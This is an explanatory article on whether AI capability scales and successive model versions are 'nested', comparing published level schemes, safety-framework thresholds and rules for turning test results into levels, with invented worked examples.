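# Nested capability levels for AI systems and skill loss between model versions

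## Capability levels, model versions and what "nested" means

A capability level is a named step on an ordered scale of what an AI system can do. Researchers use such scales to describe progress in the field, and some companies use them to decide which safety measures a system needs. Levels are nested if a system at level 3 can do everything expected at level 2, and something more. The ranking suggests that they are, but systems that solve hard problems still fail some easy ones. Similarly, new versions of a model often lose some skills while they gain others, although users tend to expect version 5 to do whatever version 4 did. Whether levels or versions nest therefore depends on exactly what "nest" means.

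### Capabilities, tests and levels

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions a person or system can carry out, how well, and under what conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes among these conditions the configuration settings, the tools available to the system and the amount of computation it may use. For example, a model with web search may answer questions that the same model fails without it.

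Testers see a system's answers to test items, which are individual questions or tasks, but can't observe the capability itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of items used to compare systems, and a benchmark score is usually the share of items a system gets right. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test items, so a score of 90% means about 1,187 correct answers, but it doesn't show which items the system got right.

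Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance, the result on a particular test, from capability, which an evaluator has to infer from many results because each item draws on several abilities at once. For example, a wrong answer to a word problem may come from weak arithmetic or from misreading a sentence. Burden connects this view with a definition under which a model has a capability if it succeeds whenever its output is best described as an attempt at the task. Under that definition, a refusal lowers the score but doesn't show that the model lacks the capability.

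A capability level summarizes many such results as one step on a scale. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. To count as "Competent" on their scale, a general system must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They expected "most" to mean a very high share but probably less than 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite having gaps too. They placed the chatbots of 2023 one step lower, at "Emerging", although those chatbots already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level. No single level describes such an uneven profile of strong and weak skills well.

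### Model lines and versions

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network. A model version is one release with its own fixed weights, and a model line is a series of versions under a common name. Anthropic sells several lines of its Claude models at the same time, including Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both belong to the Opus line.

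Model lines gain new versions quickly. Google, for example, released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within three and a half months of 2026 (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, 2026). Developers can work at this pace because they train in stages and can repeat the later stages without the earlier ones. Pre-training, the first large-scale stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the result, for example by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones, and needs less computation. After release, developers collect feedback and fix problems, often by fine-tuning the previous version further. A new version may also come from a fresh pre-training run, in which case it inherits none of the old weights.

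The model name a customer types does not always identify a single version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, and an updated model gets a new ID. Anthropic adds that the serving infrastructure, such as safety classifiers and request routing, can still change and cause minor differences in behavior. OpenAI offers a name, chat-latest, that it moves to newer models as ChatGPT changes, so a customer who used that name before and after the update of October 7, 2026 used two versions. A product also surrounds its model with a harness, meaning software, instructions and settings, and users can mistake a change in the harness for a change in the model.

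### Three claims behind one word

A scale is strictly nested if, as written, each level requires everything the level below requires and something more. If R₁ is the set of requirements for level 1, R₂ the set for level 2, and so on, then R₁ ⊂ R₂ ⊂ R₃, where ⊂ means that the set on the right contains every member of the set on the left and at least one more. R₂ is then a strict extension of R₁. Without the additional requirement, two levels could differ only in name. Some scales raise a threshold instead of adding a task. "At least the 90th percentile" implies "at least the 50th percentile" without listing it, so the sets must include implied requirements.

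Anyone can check whether a scale is strictly nested by reading it, without testing any systems. On a strictly nested scale, every system that qualifies for level 3 also qualifies for level 2 by definition. A system that does the new level 3 task but fails a level 1 task does not qualify for level 3.

On a cumulative scale, a system that passes a harder step also reliably passes all the easier ones. Only test results can establish whether real systems behave this way, and the evidence gives reason for doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged" because systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, also describes how a website's pop-up advertisement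 could disrupt an agent's entire task. These examples come from different systems and are no longer recent, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is now.

People also use "nested" for successive releases, meaning that each new version keeps what its predecessor could do. Such an update is regression-free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to assuming this when it describes repeated fine-tuning as a way for capabilities to "accumulate across successive training rounds while maintaining stability". Yu and colleagues tested the assumption by having language models grade the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3, changing the model version but not the instructions. Updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised exact agreement with human graders from 24% to 41% on one of their two test sets, but the update had a regression rate of 6.7% across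 both sets. They concluded that new versions shift the way a model decides "rather than strictly subsuming past capabilities". Relevance grading is a narrow task with fuzzy boundaries between grades, so the loss may be larger or smaller on other tasks.

A small example shows how one of the three claims can be true while another is false. It uses three tasks, listed from easiest to hardest: correcting the spelling in a letter, summarizing a report and repairing a faulty program. Level 1 requires the first task, and level 2 requires the first two. The wording of level 3 and the abilities of the two model versions vary from case to case.

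| Case | Level 3 requires | Old version passes | New version passes | Strict nesting | Cumulative results | Regression-free update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | spelling, summary, repair | spelling, summary, repair | spelling, summary | holds | fails nowhere | fails |
| Gap at the bottom | spelling, summary, repair | repair | summary, repair | holds | fails | holds |
| Loose wording | repair only | spelling, summary | spelling, summary, repair | fails | fails nowhere | holds |

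In the lost-skill case, the new version can no longer repair programs, but neither version passes a harder task while failing an easier one. In the case with the gap at the bottom, the update only adds skills, but neither version can correct spelling, so on a strict reading of the scale neither reaches even level 1. In the loose-wording case, level 3 tests only program repair, though the two versions happen to fit the levels anyway. A later system that could only repair programs would still earn level 3, and a reader who assumed that level 3 included writing summaries would be wrong.

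### Why some systems have no rank

Levels form a total order, meaning that of any two different levels, one is higher. Benchmark scores do too, apart from ties, so a leaderboard can rank every system against every other. Systems can also be compared by the sets of tasks they pass, with one ranking above another only when it passes everything the other passes and more. This order is partial, because some pairs can't be ranked. For example, if the old version passes spelling and summary, and the new version passes summary and repair, neither ranks above the other.

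A total score doesn't show this problem. Both versions pass two of the three tasks, so they tie. The new version would move ahead if the test included a second programming task that only it passes, and the old version would move ahead if the extra task were a spelling task that only it passes. The ranking then depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the systems.

The share of pairs that cannot be ranked grows as a test adds tasks. Three tasks allow eight combinations of passes and failures, which make 28 pairs, and 9 of those pairs cannot be ranked. Ten tasks allow 1,024 combinations, and about 89% of the pairs cannot be ranked. The share is probably much lower among real systems, because a system that is good at one thing tends to be good at others, but even some closely related systems cannot be ranked. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two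 image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images.

A cumulative scale removes the difficulty by allowing only certain combinations of passed tasks. Of the eight combinations in the example, four fit: no task, spelling alone, spelling and summary, or all three. Any two of these can be ranked, and readers can tell from the level exactly which tasks a system passes. If results aren't cumulative, the level number doesn't show which tasks the system passed.

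### Regressions and flips

A regression is the loss, in a newer version, of something an earlier version did correctly. Yan and colleagues took the word from the software industry, where it means that performance deteriorates after an update. It is unrelated to statistical regression. They call a change on a single item a negative flip if the old version got the item right and the new version gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the change is from wrong to right. In their example, an update to a program that manages a photo collection may reduce the total number of errors, but each new mistake on an old photo still feels like a step backward to the owner.

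Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give examples of questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly and its successor, Qwen3, got wrong. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old version chose the blue whale, the benchmark's correct answer, and the new one chose the howler monkey. A word problem asked for the income from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old version correctly answered 7,425. The new version answered 2,925, which is the total if only one weekday is counted instead of five. Sheng and Lu picked these cases afterwards as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

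A single flip is also weak evidence that a model has lost a capability, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) contains an invented example in which a model attempts ten tasks four times each. At first, it solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. In one kind of decline, it solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, so it has lost the ability to solve three tasks. In another, it still solves nine tasks on some attempts, but no task on all four. It can solve as many tasks as before, but a user can no longer rely on it to solve any of them. Both declines produce negative flips in a test that gives each version one attempt per task.

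Under a strict reading of the regression-free standard, an update fails if it causes even one lasting negative flip. Yan and colleagues found negative flips in every pair of image classifiers they compared, even when the new model was far more accurate. A perfect record over thousands of items is therefore too much to expect, so it is more useful to ask how many items a new version loses and whether anyone depends on them.

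### Who relies on which claim

Buyers depend mainly on updates that don't introduce regressions. A company that has built software around one version wants the next to keep its billing logic correct and its output in a format that other programs can read. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose regressions, so customers have to find them after updating. The word "upgrade" is little help. Anthropic's *migration guide* calls Claude Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Claude Opus 4.8, then lists two changes that break existing code and two features that the new model lacks. A buyer could resolve all four of these interface and service issues and still not know whether the new version handles last year's invoices as well as the old one did.

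Developers assume that results are cumulative whenever they test a release on hard benchmarks and take the easy skills for granted. This saves money and loses no information if the assumption is true, but otherwise the skipped tests may be the ones that would have exposed a loss. Sheng and Lu observe that people judge each release almost entirely by its average accuracy, which can rise even when the new version fails items that the old one got right. Developers who fine-tune each version from the last have another reason to want regression-free updates, because a skill lost in one round may still be missing in the next.

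The wording of a scale matters first to people who attach safety duties to its levels. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied containment and deployment measures to a series of AI safety levels. Strict nesting suits this purpose because a system can't reach a higher level without also meeting the conditions that trigger the duties at lower levels. But the same rule can let a dangerous system escape those duties if its skills are uneven. The version in the example that could repair programs but not correct spelling reached no level at all. If its one skill had been dangerous, a rule requiring every easier skill first would have left it with no duties attached. Morris and colleagues had a related worry about the order in which skills arrive, giving the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.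 Unless tests show that results are cumulative, it is safer to attach the duty to the dangerous capability itself.

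## How published scales define and order their levels

Published scales order their levels by different criteria, including performance relative to people, task difficulty, the number of kinds of task a system can handle, how much supervision it needs, and how much harm it could do. Whether a higher level includes the lower ones depends largely on the criterion. A system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults at a task also outperforms 50% of them, but a system that can run a company may be unable to invent anything, even if the scale places invention at a lower level. The scales also differ in what they rate, from a single model to the best the whole field can do.

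### Performance compared with people

In the Levels of AGI scale from Google DeepMind, Morris and colleagues separate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). They divide generality into two categories, narrow and general, and performance into six levels. The narrow systems below are among their examples from 2023.

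| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
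| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group excludes people who can't read and write English. The thresholds from Competent upward nest automatically within a single task, but the levels don't nest across tasks. For example, AlphaFold is rated two levels above Grammarly but can't correct spelling.

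A general system earns a level by performing at that level or better on most cognitive tasks. It may do much better on some, so a Competent system could be Superhuman at chess. Morris and colleagues did not fix the share of tasks that counts as "most". They mentioned 90% only as an example and called the right share an open research question. They also left open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

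Suppose that "most" meant nine tasks out of ten at every level. A system at the 90th percentile on nine tasks is also above the 50th percentile on those nine, so every Expert system also qualifies as Competent, and the levels are strictly nested. But the rule sets only how many tasks a system must pass, not which ones, so a higher-level system can lack a skill that a lower-level one has. For example, if a Competent system fails only at translation and an Expert system fails only at arithmetic, a customer who moves from the first to the second gains translation but loses arithmetic.

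Morris and colleagues also describe how a tester would settle a dispute about a level, but their criteria are loosely worded. A tester need only find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately to show that it has not reached a level. To show that it has, the system must pass the majority of a benchmark, including new tasks that testers add. A system with an uneven profile could meet both conditions. They did not build the benchmark, so nobody can yet say how often this would happen.

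A system's level also depends on who is using it. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write the instructions needed to get its best results. They also suggested that a Superhuman general system, at the top of the scale, might do things no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals. Percentiles are of little use for such tasks, since any success beats every human.

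Other definitions of AGI measure something other than performance relative to skilled adults, so a level on one scale does not convert into a level on another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the Levels of AGI with a battery of psychological tests and with François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills, and concludes that the three measure different quantities. It then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological tests and on learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another scorer might reach different verdicts.

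### Difficulty and the history of the field

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published nine scales of AI capability in June 2025. Six cover mental and social abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge and memory, and metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking. The other three cover vision, object handling and robot intelligence. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that each scale has five levels, ordered from the easiest abilities to the hardest. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, and a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

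The experts who wrote these levels ordered them by difficulty and by the main steps in each field's development, with what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what remained at the top. The field as a whole will tend to look cumulative on these scales because their designers knew which steps had come first. In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, all nine ratings are at level 2 or 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales.

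The OECD has worded its rating rule in two ways. According to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability robustly and reliably "up to that level", which is close to strict nesting. In the overview of ratings, a system needs only most of the aspects described at its level. For language, the experts placed large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on the border between levels 2 and 3. The models could not learn dynamically, reasoned poorly and made up false information, but the experts gave them level 3 because they had most of the other level 3 abilities. Under the stricter wording, the models would presumably have stayed at level 2.

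A rating also describes the state of the art, which may come from a different kind of system on each scale. The OECD warns that any specific system may lack some of the abilities. On problem solving, the best systems were symbolic programs, which follow explicit logical rules and excel at tasks such as planning deliveries. They reached level 2, while language models reached only level 1. On creativity, the OECD's example at level 3 was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. AI's ratings of level 3 in language and level 2 in problem solving came from different technologies, so they don't show that one system can do both.

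Even within a single scale, the OECD found systems that had some abilities from a higher level but lacked others from a lower one. Language models could handle problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the OECD judged them closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve. On social interaction, it rated both the language model GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2, though their strengths were nearly opposite. GPT-4o had a strong memory of past interactions but no body or sense of identity. AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

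Many of the lower-level descriptions mix abilities with limitations, and the limitations need to be removed before anyone can check whether the levels nest. On the language scale, a level 1 system handles only text, in only one language, and can't learn beyond the rules people wrote for it. Level 3 systems don't, and shouldn't, fit that description. Without the limitations, the language scale nests fairly well. For example, the number of modalities, such as text, speech and images, rises from one to two, then to most and finally to all.

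The same level number can represent different amounts of progress on different scales. The OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory requires a system to no longer hallucinate, or state false information as fact, at level 5, while its metacognition scale puts a closely related ability, critically evaluating knowledge, at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonize the two.

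These ratings date from November 2024, before the release of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, so as a measure of current AI they are mainly of historical interest. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. It has also published a technical report that contains the methods behind the nine scales and a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which was omitted from the first release. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a more recent OECD working paper, uses the nine scales to calculate how far AI falls short of what each occupation requires. Because the ratings describe the best performance across all AI systems, a small gap does not necessarily mean that any one system could meet all the requirements of the job.

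### Kinds of work and breadth

OpenAI's five stages differ more in kind than in difficulty. The company presented them to staff in July 2024, and the public learned the definitions through press reports. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid invention; and a final stage at which AI does the work of an organization. An OpenAI spokesperson gave Fortune (2024) the same sequence. ForkLog, a news site summarizing Bloomberg's original report, adds that a reasoner should handle basic tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and that an agent should be able to act for a user over several days. OpenAI said it might adjust the stages over time.

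These short definitions don't require a system at one stage to do the work of the stages below. A system might be able to book travel and process invoices for days but not solve a doctoral-level problem, which would put it at the third stage but not the second. A parcel delivery firm can operate for decades without inventing anything, so an AI that did all its work would reach the last stage but might not meet the definition of the one before. The order makes more sense as a forecast of which abilities OpenAI would build first. Even if that forecast proves right for OpenAI's products, a buyer could learn little from it about which abilities a given system has.

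A scale can also rank systems by breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality above a zero point for systems that can't perform any task:

- At the first degree, an agent masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer that skill even to closely related areas.
- At the second, it masters a set of closely related tasks.
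- At the third, it works successfully in several areas that call for different mental abilities.
- At the fourth, it covers the majority of human cognitive areas.
- At the fifth, it covers all of them.

Each degree implies a wider range than the one below, but the scale doesn't specify which areas an agent must cover until the fifth degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Waymo's self-driving car at the second degree and ChatGPT-3.5 at the third, even though ChatGPT-3.5 can't drive. The required standard of performance also seems to drop at the third degree, so an agent can move up by doing more things less well. The first two degrees require mastery, while the third requires only that the agent operate successfully.

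Generality is one of four properties in their framework. The others are autonomy (how far an agent acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), and goal complexity (how intricate a goal it can pursue). They rated four systems on each property from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
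| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles give a partial order. Only three of the six pairs can be ranked, because in each of them one system scores at least as high as the other on every property and higher on some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. A higher-ranked system can't necessarily do everything a lower-ranked one can. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scores at least as high as AlphaGo on all four properties but couldn't replace it in a Go tournament.

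Only the highest level of goal complexity in the framework explicitly requires an agent to achieve everything in the preceding levels. The efficacy levels are the least nested because they combine the strength of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. An agent can reach level 3 through near-total control of a simulation, substantial influence on the real world via human intermediaries, or minor direct effects on physical objects. A level 3 agent that controls a simulation may have no effect outside it, whereas a level 2 agent may already influence what people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that adding tools to a model can change its profile. A product can therefore move up or down a level while the model's weights stay the same.

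### The division of work between people and machines

Many designers of AI scales have modeled them on the levels of driving automation from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), which rank vehicles by how much of the driving a person still has to do. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, the human does all the driving at level 0, and one automated system assists the driver at level 1. Level 2 combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

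This scale would be nested if the conditions were the same at every level, but they can differ. A level 4 taxi may operate only in one city center, so it can't drive on the motorways where a level 2 system helps drivers across a whole country. Only level 5, which covers all conditions, clearly includes the driving done at every level below.

Morris and colleagues cite the driving levels as a model for a common language about progress, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted them for their autonomy scale. But Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that, for AI agents, the driving levels combine two questions that organizations usually keep separate. An employee may be able to do a task and still need approval first. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at a technology subsidiary of ExxonMobil, therefore propose one scale for what an agent can do and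 another for what its owner allows it to do.

Their capability scale is closer to strict nesting than most. An agent at level 3 can reason, plan and use software tools. At level 4, it must reason, plan in several steps and coordinate several tools to reach a goal, and level 5 adds monitoring and adaptation. The two lowest levels are less strictly nested. An agent qualifies for level 1 through either advanced perception or simple reasoning, so a text-based adviser at level 2 presumably satisfies level 1 too, but it may be unable to label objects in a photograph, which some level 1 tools can do.

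The permission scale also has five levels, ranging from agents that perform a single task when a person calls on them to agents that run operations within policies set in advance. An agent's capability level caps its permission level but doesn't determine it, because the owner also considers what could go wrong and whether anyone could undo it. Changes that a programming agent makes in a version-controlled repository are easy to undo, but the effects of an agent that controls a chemical process are not. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest permission level, Zheng and colleagues advise against deploying the application in its current form.

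Morris and colleagues had already partly separated the two questions by adding six levels of autonomy to their performance scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. Higher performance makes higher autonomy possible, but people may still prefer less autonomy. A learner driver, for instance, needs an ordinary car even if fully self-driving ones are on sale. A strong new model version is therefore not in itself a reason to reduce supervision, particularly if it does worse than its predecessor on tasks where the supervisor used to catch mistakes.

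### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Safety frameworks are AI companies' policies for what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Most set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability instead of giving a model an overall level. A model that crosses any threshold triggers safeguards, even if it lacks other capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy did have an overall scale, but it linked each level to specific dangerous capabilities. Morris and colleagues note that this scale was inspired by laboratory biosafety levels and placed the leading systems of the time at level 2.

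Later versions made the separation by area clearer. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets its "critical capability levels" separately for each area. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not need to show that the model was better than its predecessor at anything else. The companies revise these documents often, so the exact thresholds depend on the version.

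Thresholds of this kind avoid the problem of the system that could repair programs but reached no level because it couldn't spell. They would be harder to keep in an agreement based on general intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. Such an agreement would need to define a step, and using a single scale of overall ability would bring the same problem back.

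Safeguards can be cumulative even where capabilities aren't, because the people who write the rules decide what each level requires. In biosafety, a laboratory at each level generally follows the precautions of the level below and adds more. OpenAI's 2025 framework is similar within each area. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A company can apply such a rule without testing whether the model has every lesser skill. The drawback is that some safeguards will be unnecessary, such as those against a simple form of misuse that the model is bad at.

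Safeguards for one capability area only partly cover another. Strong protection against weight theft is useful whichever capability makes the model dangerous. But a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing against cyberattacks, so a model that crosses thresholds in both areas needs two sets of filters.

On scales of autonomy, a higher level often replaces a safeguard instead of adding one. At the third of Zheng and colleagues' permission levels, people supervise the agent's work, and its actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise limited in the damage they can do. At the fourth, people stop supervising individual steps and rely on goals and limits they set beforehand. Some risks may also shrink as capability grows. Morris and colleagues expect an Expert general system to make fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks than a Competent one, but to pose a greater threat to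 jobs. However, an Expert system needs to be good only at most tasks, so before dropping checks from a lower level, an operator would have to find out whether the system is good at the tasks those checks were meant for.

### The scales side by side

The answers in the third column concern the wording of each scale, not the test results of real systems.

| Scale | What orders the levels | Must a higher level include the lower? | What it rates |
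|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | performance relative to skilled adults | yes, if "most tasks" means the same share at every level; the tasks passed may still differ | one system, on one task or on most cognitive tasks |
| OECD indicators | difficulty, and the order in which researchers solved problems | intended, but the rule varies between "all" and "most" aspects | the best AI of any kind in each of nine areas |
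| OpenAI's five stages | kind of work | no | progress toward AGI |
| Degrees of generality | number and variety of areas covered | in breadth, yes; in specific skills, only at the top | one agent, including its tools |
| SAE driving levels | how much of the driving a person must do | only level 5 clearly does, since conditions can differ | the division of driving between person and vehicle |
| Capability scale for agents | reasoning, planning and use of tools | largely, and most clearly from level 3 up | what one agent can do |
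| Permission scale for agents | how much control people hand over | no, since advance limits replace supervision | what an owner allows in one deployment |
| Safety framework thresholds | severity of the danger within one area | generally within an area, not between areas | one model's dangerous capabilities |

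## Choosing the rule that turns test results into a level

A scale describes what each level requires, but testers also need a rule for turning a list of passes and failures into a level. The rule determines how many failures a system may have, and whether success on hard tasks makes up for failure on easy ones. Testers who agree on every result but use different rules can still report different levels, and can even disagree about whether a new version is an improvement.

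### Four rules

Suppose a scale has levels 1 to L, with several tasks at each level, and testers give every system the same tasks. Let sₖ be the share of level k tasks that a system passes, so passing four out of five gives sₖ = 0.8.

- Under the strict rule, a system's level is the highest k for which s₁ to sₖ all equal 1. The system must pass every task at that level and at every lower level.
- Under the share rule, the level is the highest k for which s₁ to sₖ are all at least t, a share that testers set in advance, such as 0.8.
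- Under the top-level rule, the level is the highest k for which sₖ is more than 0.5. Results at lower levels don't matter.
- Under the average rule, testers calculate (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L) / L, so strength at one level offsets weakness at another. They then need cutoffs to convert the average into a level. One way is to multiply it by L and round down.

A system that doesn't meet the condition at any level gets level 0. The strict rule never gives a higher level than the share rule, and if t is more than 0.5, the share rule never gives a higher level than the top-level rule.

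The strict rule and the share rule both keep the levels strictly nested, but only the strict rule guarantees that a system at a given level can do particular tasks. The Levels of AGI scale is closest to the share rule but does not specify t. The OECD's two wordings, "all" aspects and "most" aspects, correspond roughly to the strict rule and the share rule, respectively.

### One update under four rules

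In this invented example, a scale has four levels with five tasks each. The new version passes one more task overall than the old one.

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| New | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 |

The last column below shows the fewest of the 15 tasks at levels 1 to 3 that a system could pass and still get level 3.

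| Rule | Old version | New version | Fewest passes behind a level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | level 1 | level 0 | 15 |
| Share (t = 0.8) | level 3 | level 4 | 12 |
| Top-level | level 4 | level 4 | 3 |
| Average | level 3 (3.4 before rounding) | level 3 (3.6 before rounding) | 10 |

Under the strict rule, the old version stops at level 1 because it fails one task at level 2. The new version fails a level 1 task, so it gets level 0 even though it passes 14 of the 15 harder tasks. Under the share rule, four passes out of five are enough. The old version misses that threshold only at level 4, and the new one meets it at every level. The top-level rule puts both versions at level 4, since even the old version passes three of the five tasks there, which is a majority. The average rises from 85% to 90%, which leaves the level at 3 if testers round down but raises it to 4 if they round to the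 nearest whole number.

The threshold t matters as much as the rule. At t = 0.6, both versions reach level 4. At t = 0.8, the update raises the level by one. At t = 0.9, a system must pass all five tasks at each level, so the share rule becomes the strict rule and the update lowers the level. A developer who picked the threshold after seeing the results could therefore report a tie, an upgrade or a downgrade. Publishing the rule and the threshold before testing guards against this.

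Under any of the four rules, a lower level on the same tasks means that the new version failed at least one task the old one passed. But a new version can also lose tasks and still get a higher level. In the example, the new version lost one task at level 1 and may have lost another at level 4, where the rise from three passes to four could be one gain, or two gains and one loss.

### Arguments about strict nesting

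The main argument for the strict rule is that a buyer who knows a system is at level 3 also knows, without seeing the test report, that it passed all 15 tasks up to that level. Anyone can refute the rating by finding one failure, and a developer can't make up for weak basics with strengths elsewhere. Under the top-level rule, by contrast, a system could reach level 4 by passing three difficult tasks and nothing else.

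Weak basics can also cause failures on harder work. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment with a small artificial task. The lower skill was adding up numbers from a board of records. The higher skill was predicting what kind of board would come next, using one of those sums and information carried over from earlier boards. A neural network that learned the higher skill still had gaps in the lower one, and these explained some of its prediction failures. A test of the higher skill alone would have shown those failures but not their source. The task is far simpler than anything people use language models for, so the result shows that such gaps can form but doesn't establish how common they are in large models.

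The most common complaint about the strict rule is that one trivial failure can keep a strong system from reaching a level. The new version in the example passes 90% of the tasks and gets the same level as a system that passes none. Such failures become more likely as a test grows. If a system has a 99% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance of passing all 20 tasks but only a 37% chance of passing all of a set of 100. Adding tasks to make the guarantee more meaningful therefore also makes the level harder to reach. Under the share rule with t = 0.8, the same system would reach level 4 on the 20-task test more than 99% of the time.

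Defenders of the strict rule can reply that testers should repeat a failed task before counting the failure, and should require only tasks whose failure would matter to someone. Repeating a task helps when the failure was bad luck, but a system with a real, harmless gap would still fail. Leaving out unimportant tasks addresses that problem, but people may disagree about which gaps are harmless, and a shorter list of required tasks guarantees less.

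People don't do well under strict rules either. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning. One standard they describe is scoring above the human median on all ten. Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share is higher, but still less than half. A system that meets this standard is therefore more evenly capable than a typical person. The standard may be a good one for a machine meant to replace any worker, but calling it "as good as the median person" would be misleading.

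The other serious objection to the strict rule is that dangerous strengths go unseen. The program-repairing system described earlier, for example, reached no level because it couldn't spell. A more lenient rule wouldn't solve this, since a sufficiently lopsided system would fail the share rule too. Separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities, like those in safety frameworks, solve the problem while letting the level still serve as a guarantee.

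### Averages and weakest links

Averaging avoids the problem of a single trivial failure, but it can also let a system score well despite serious ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten areas, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and adapts tests designed for people. Each area contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100.

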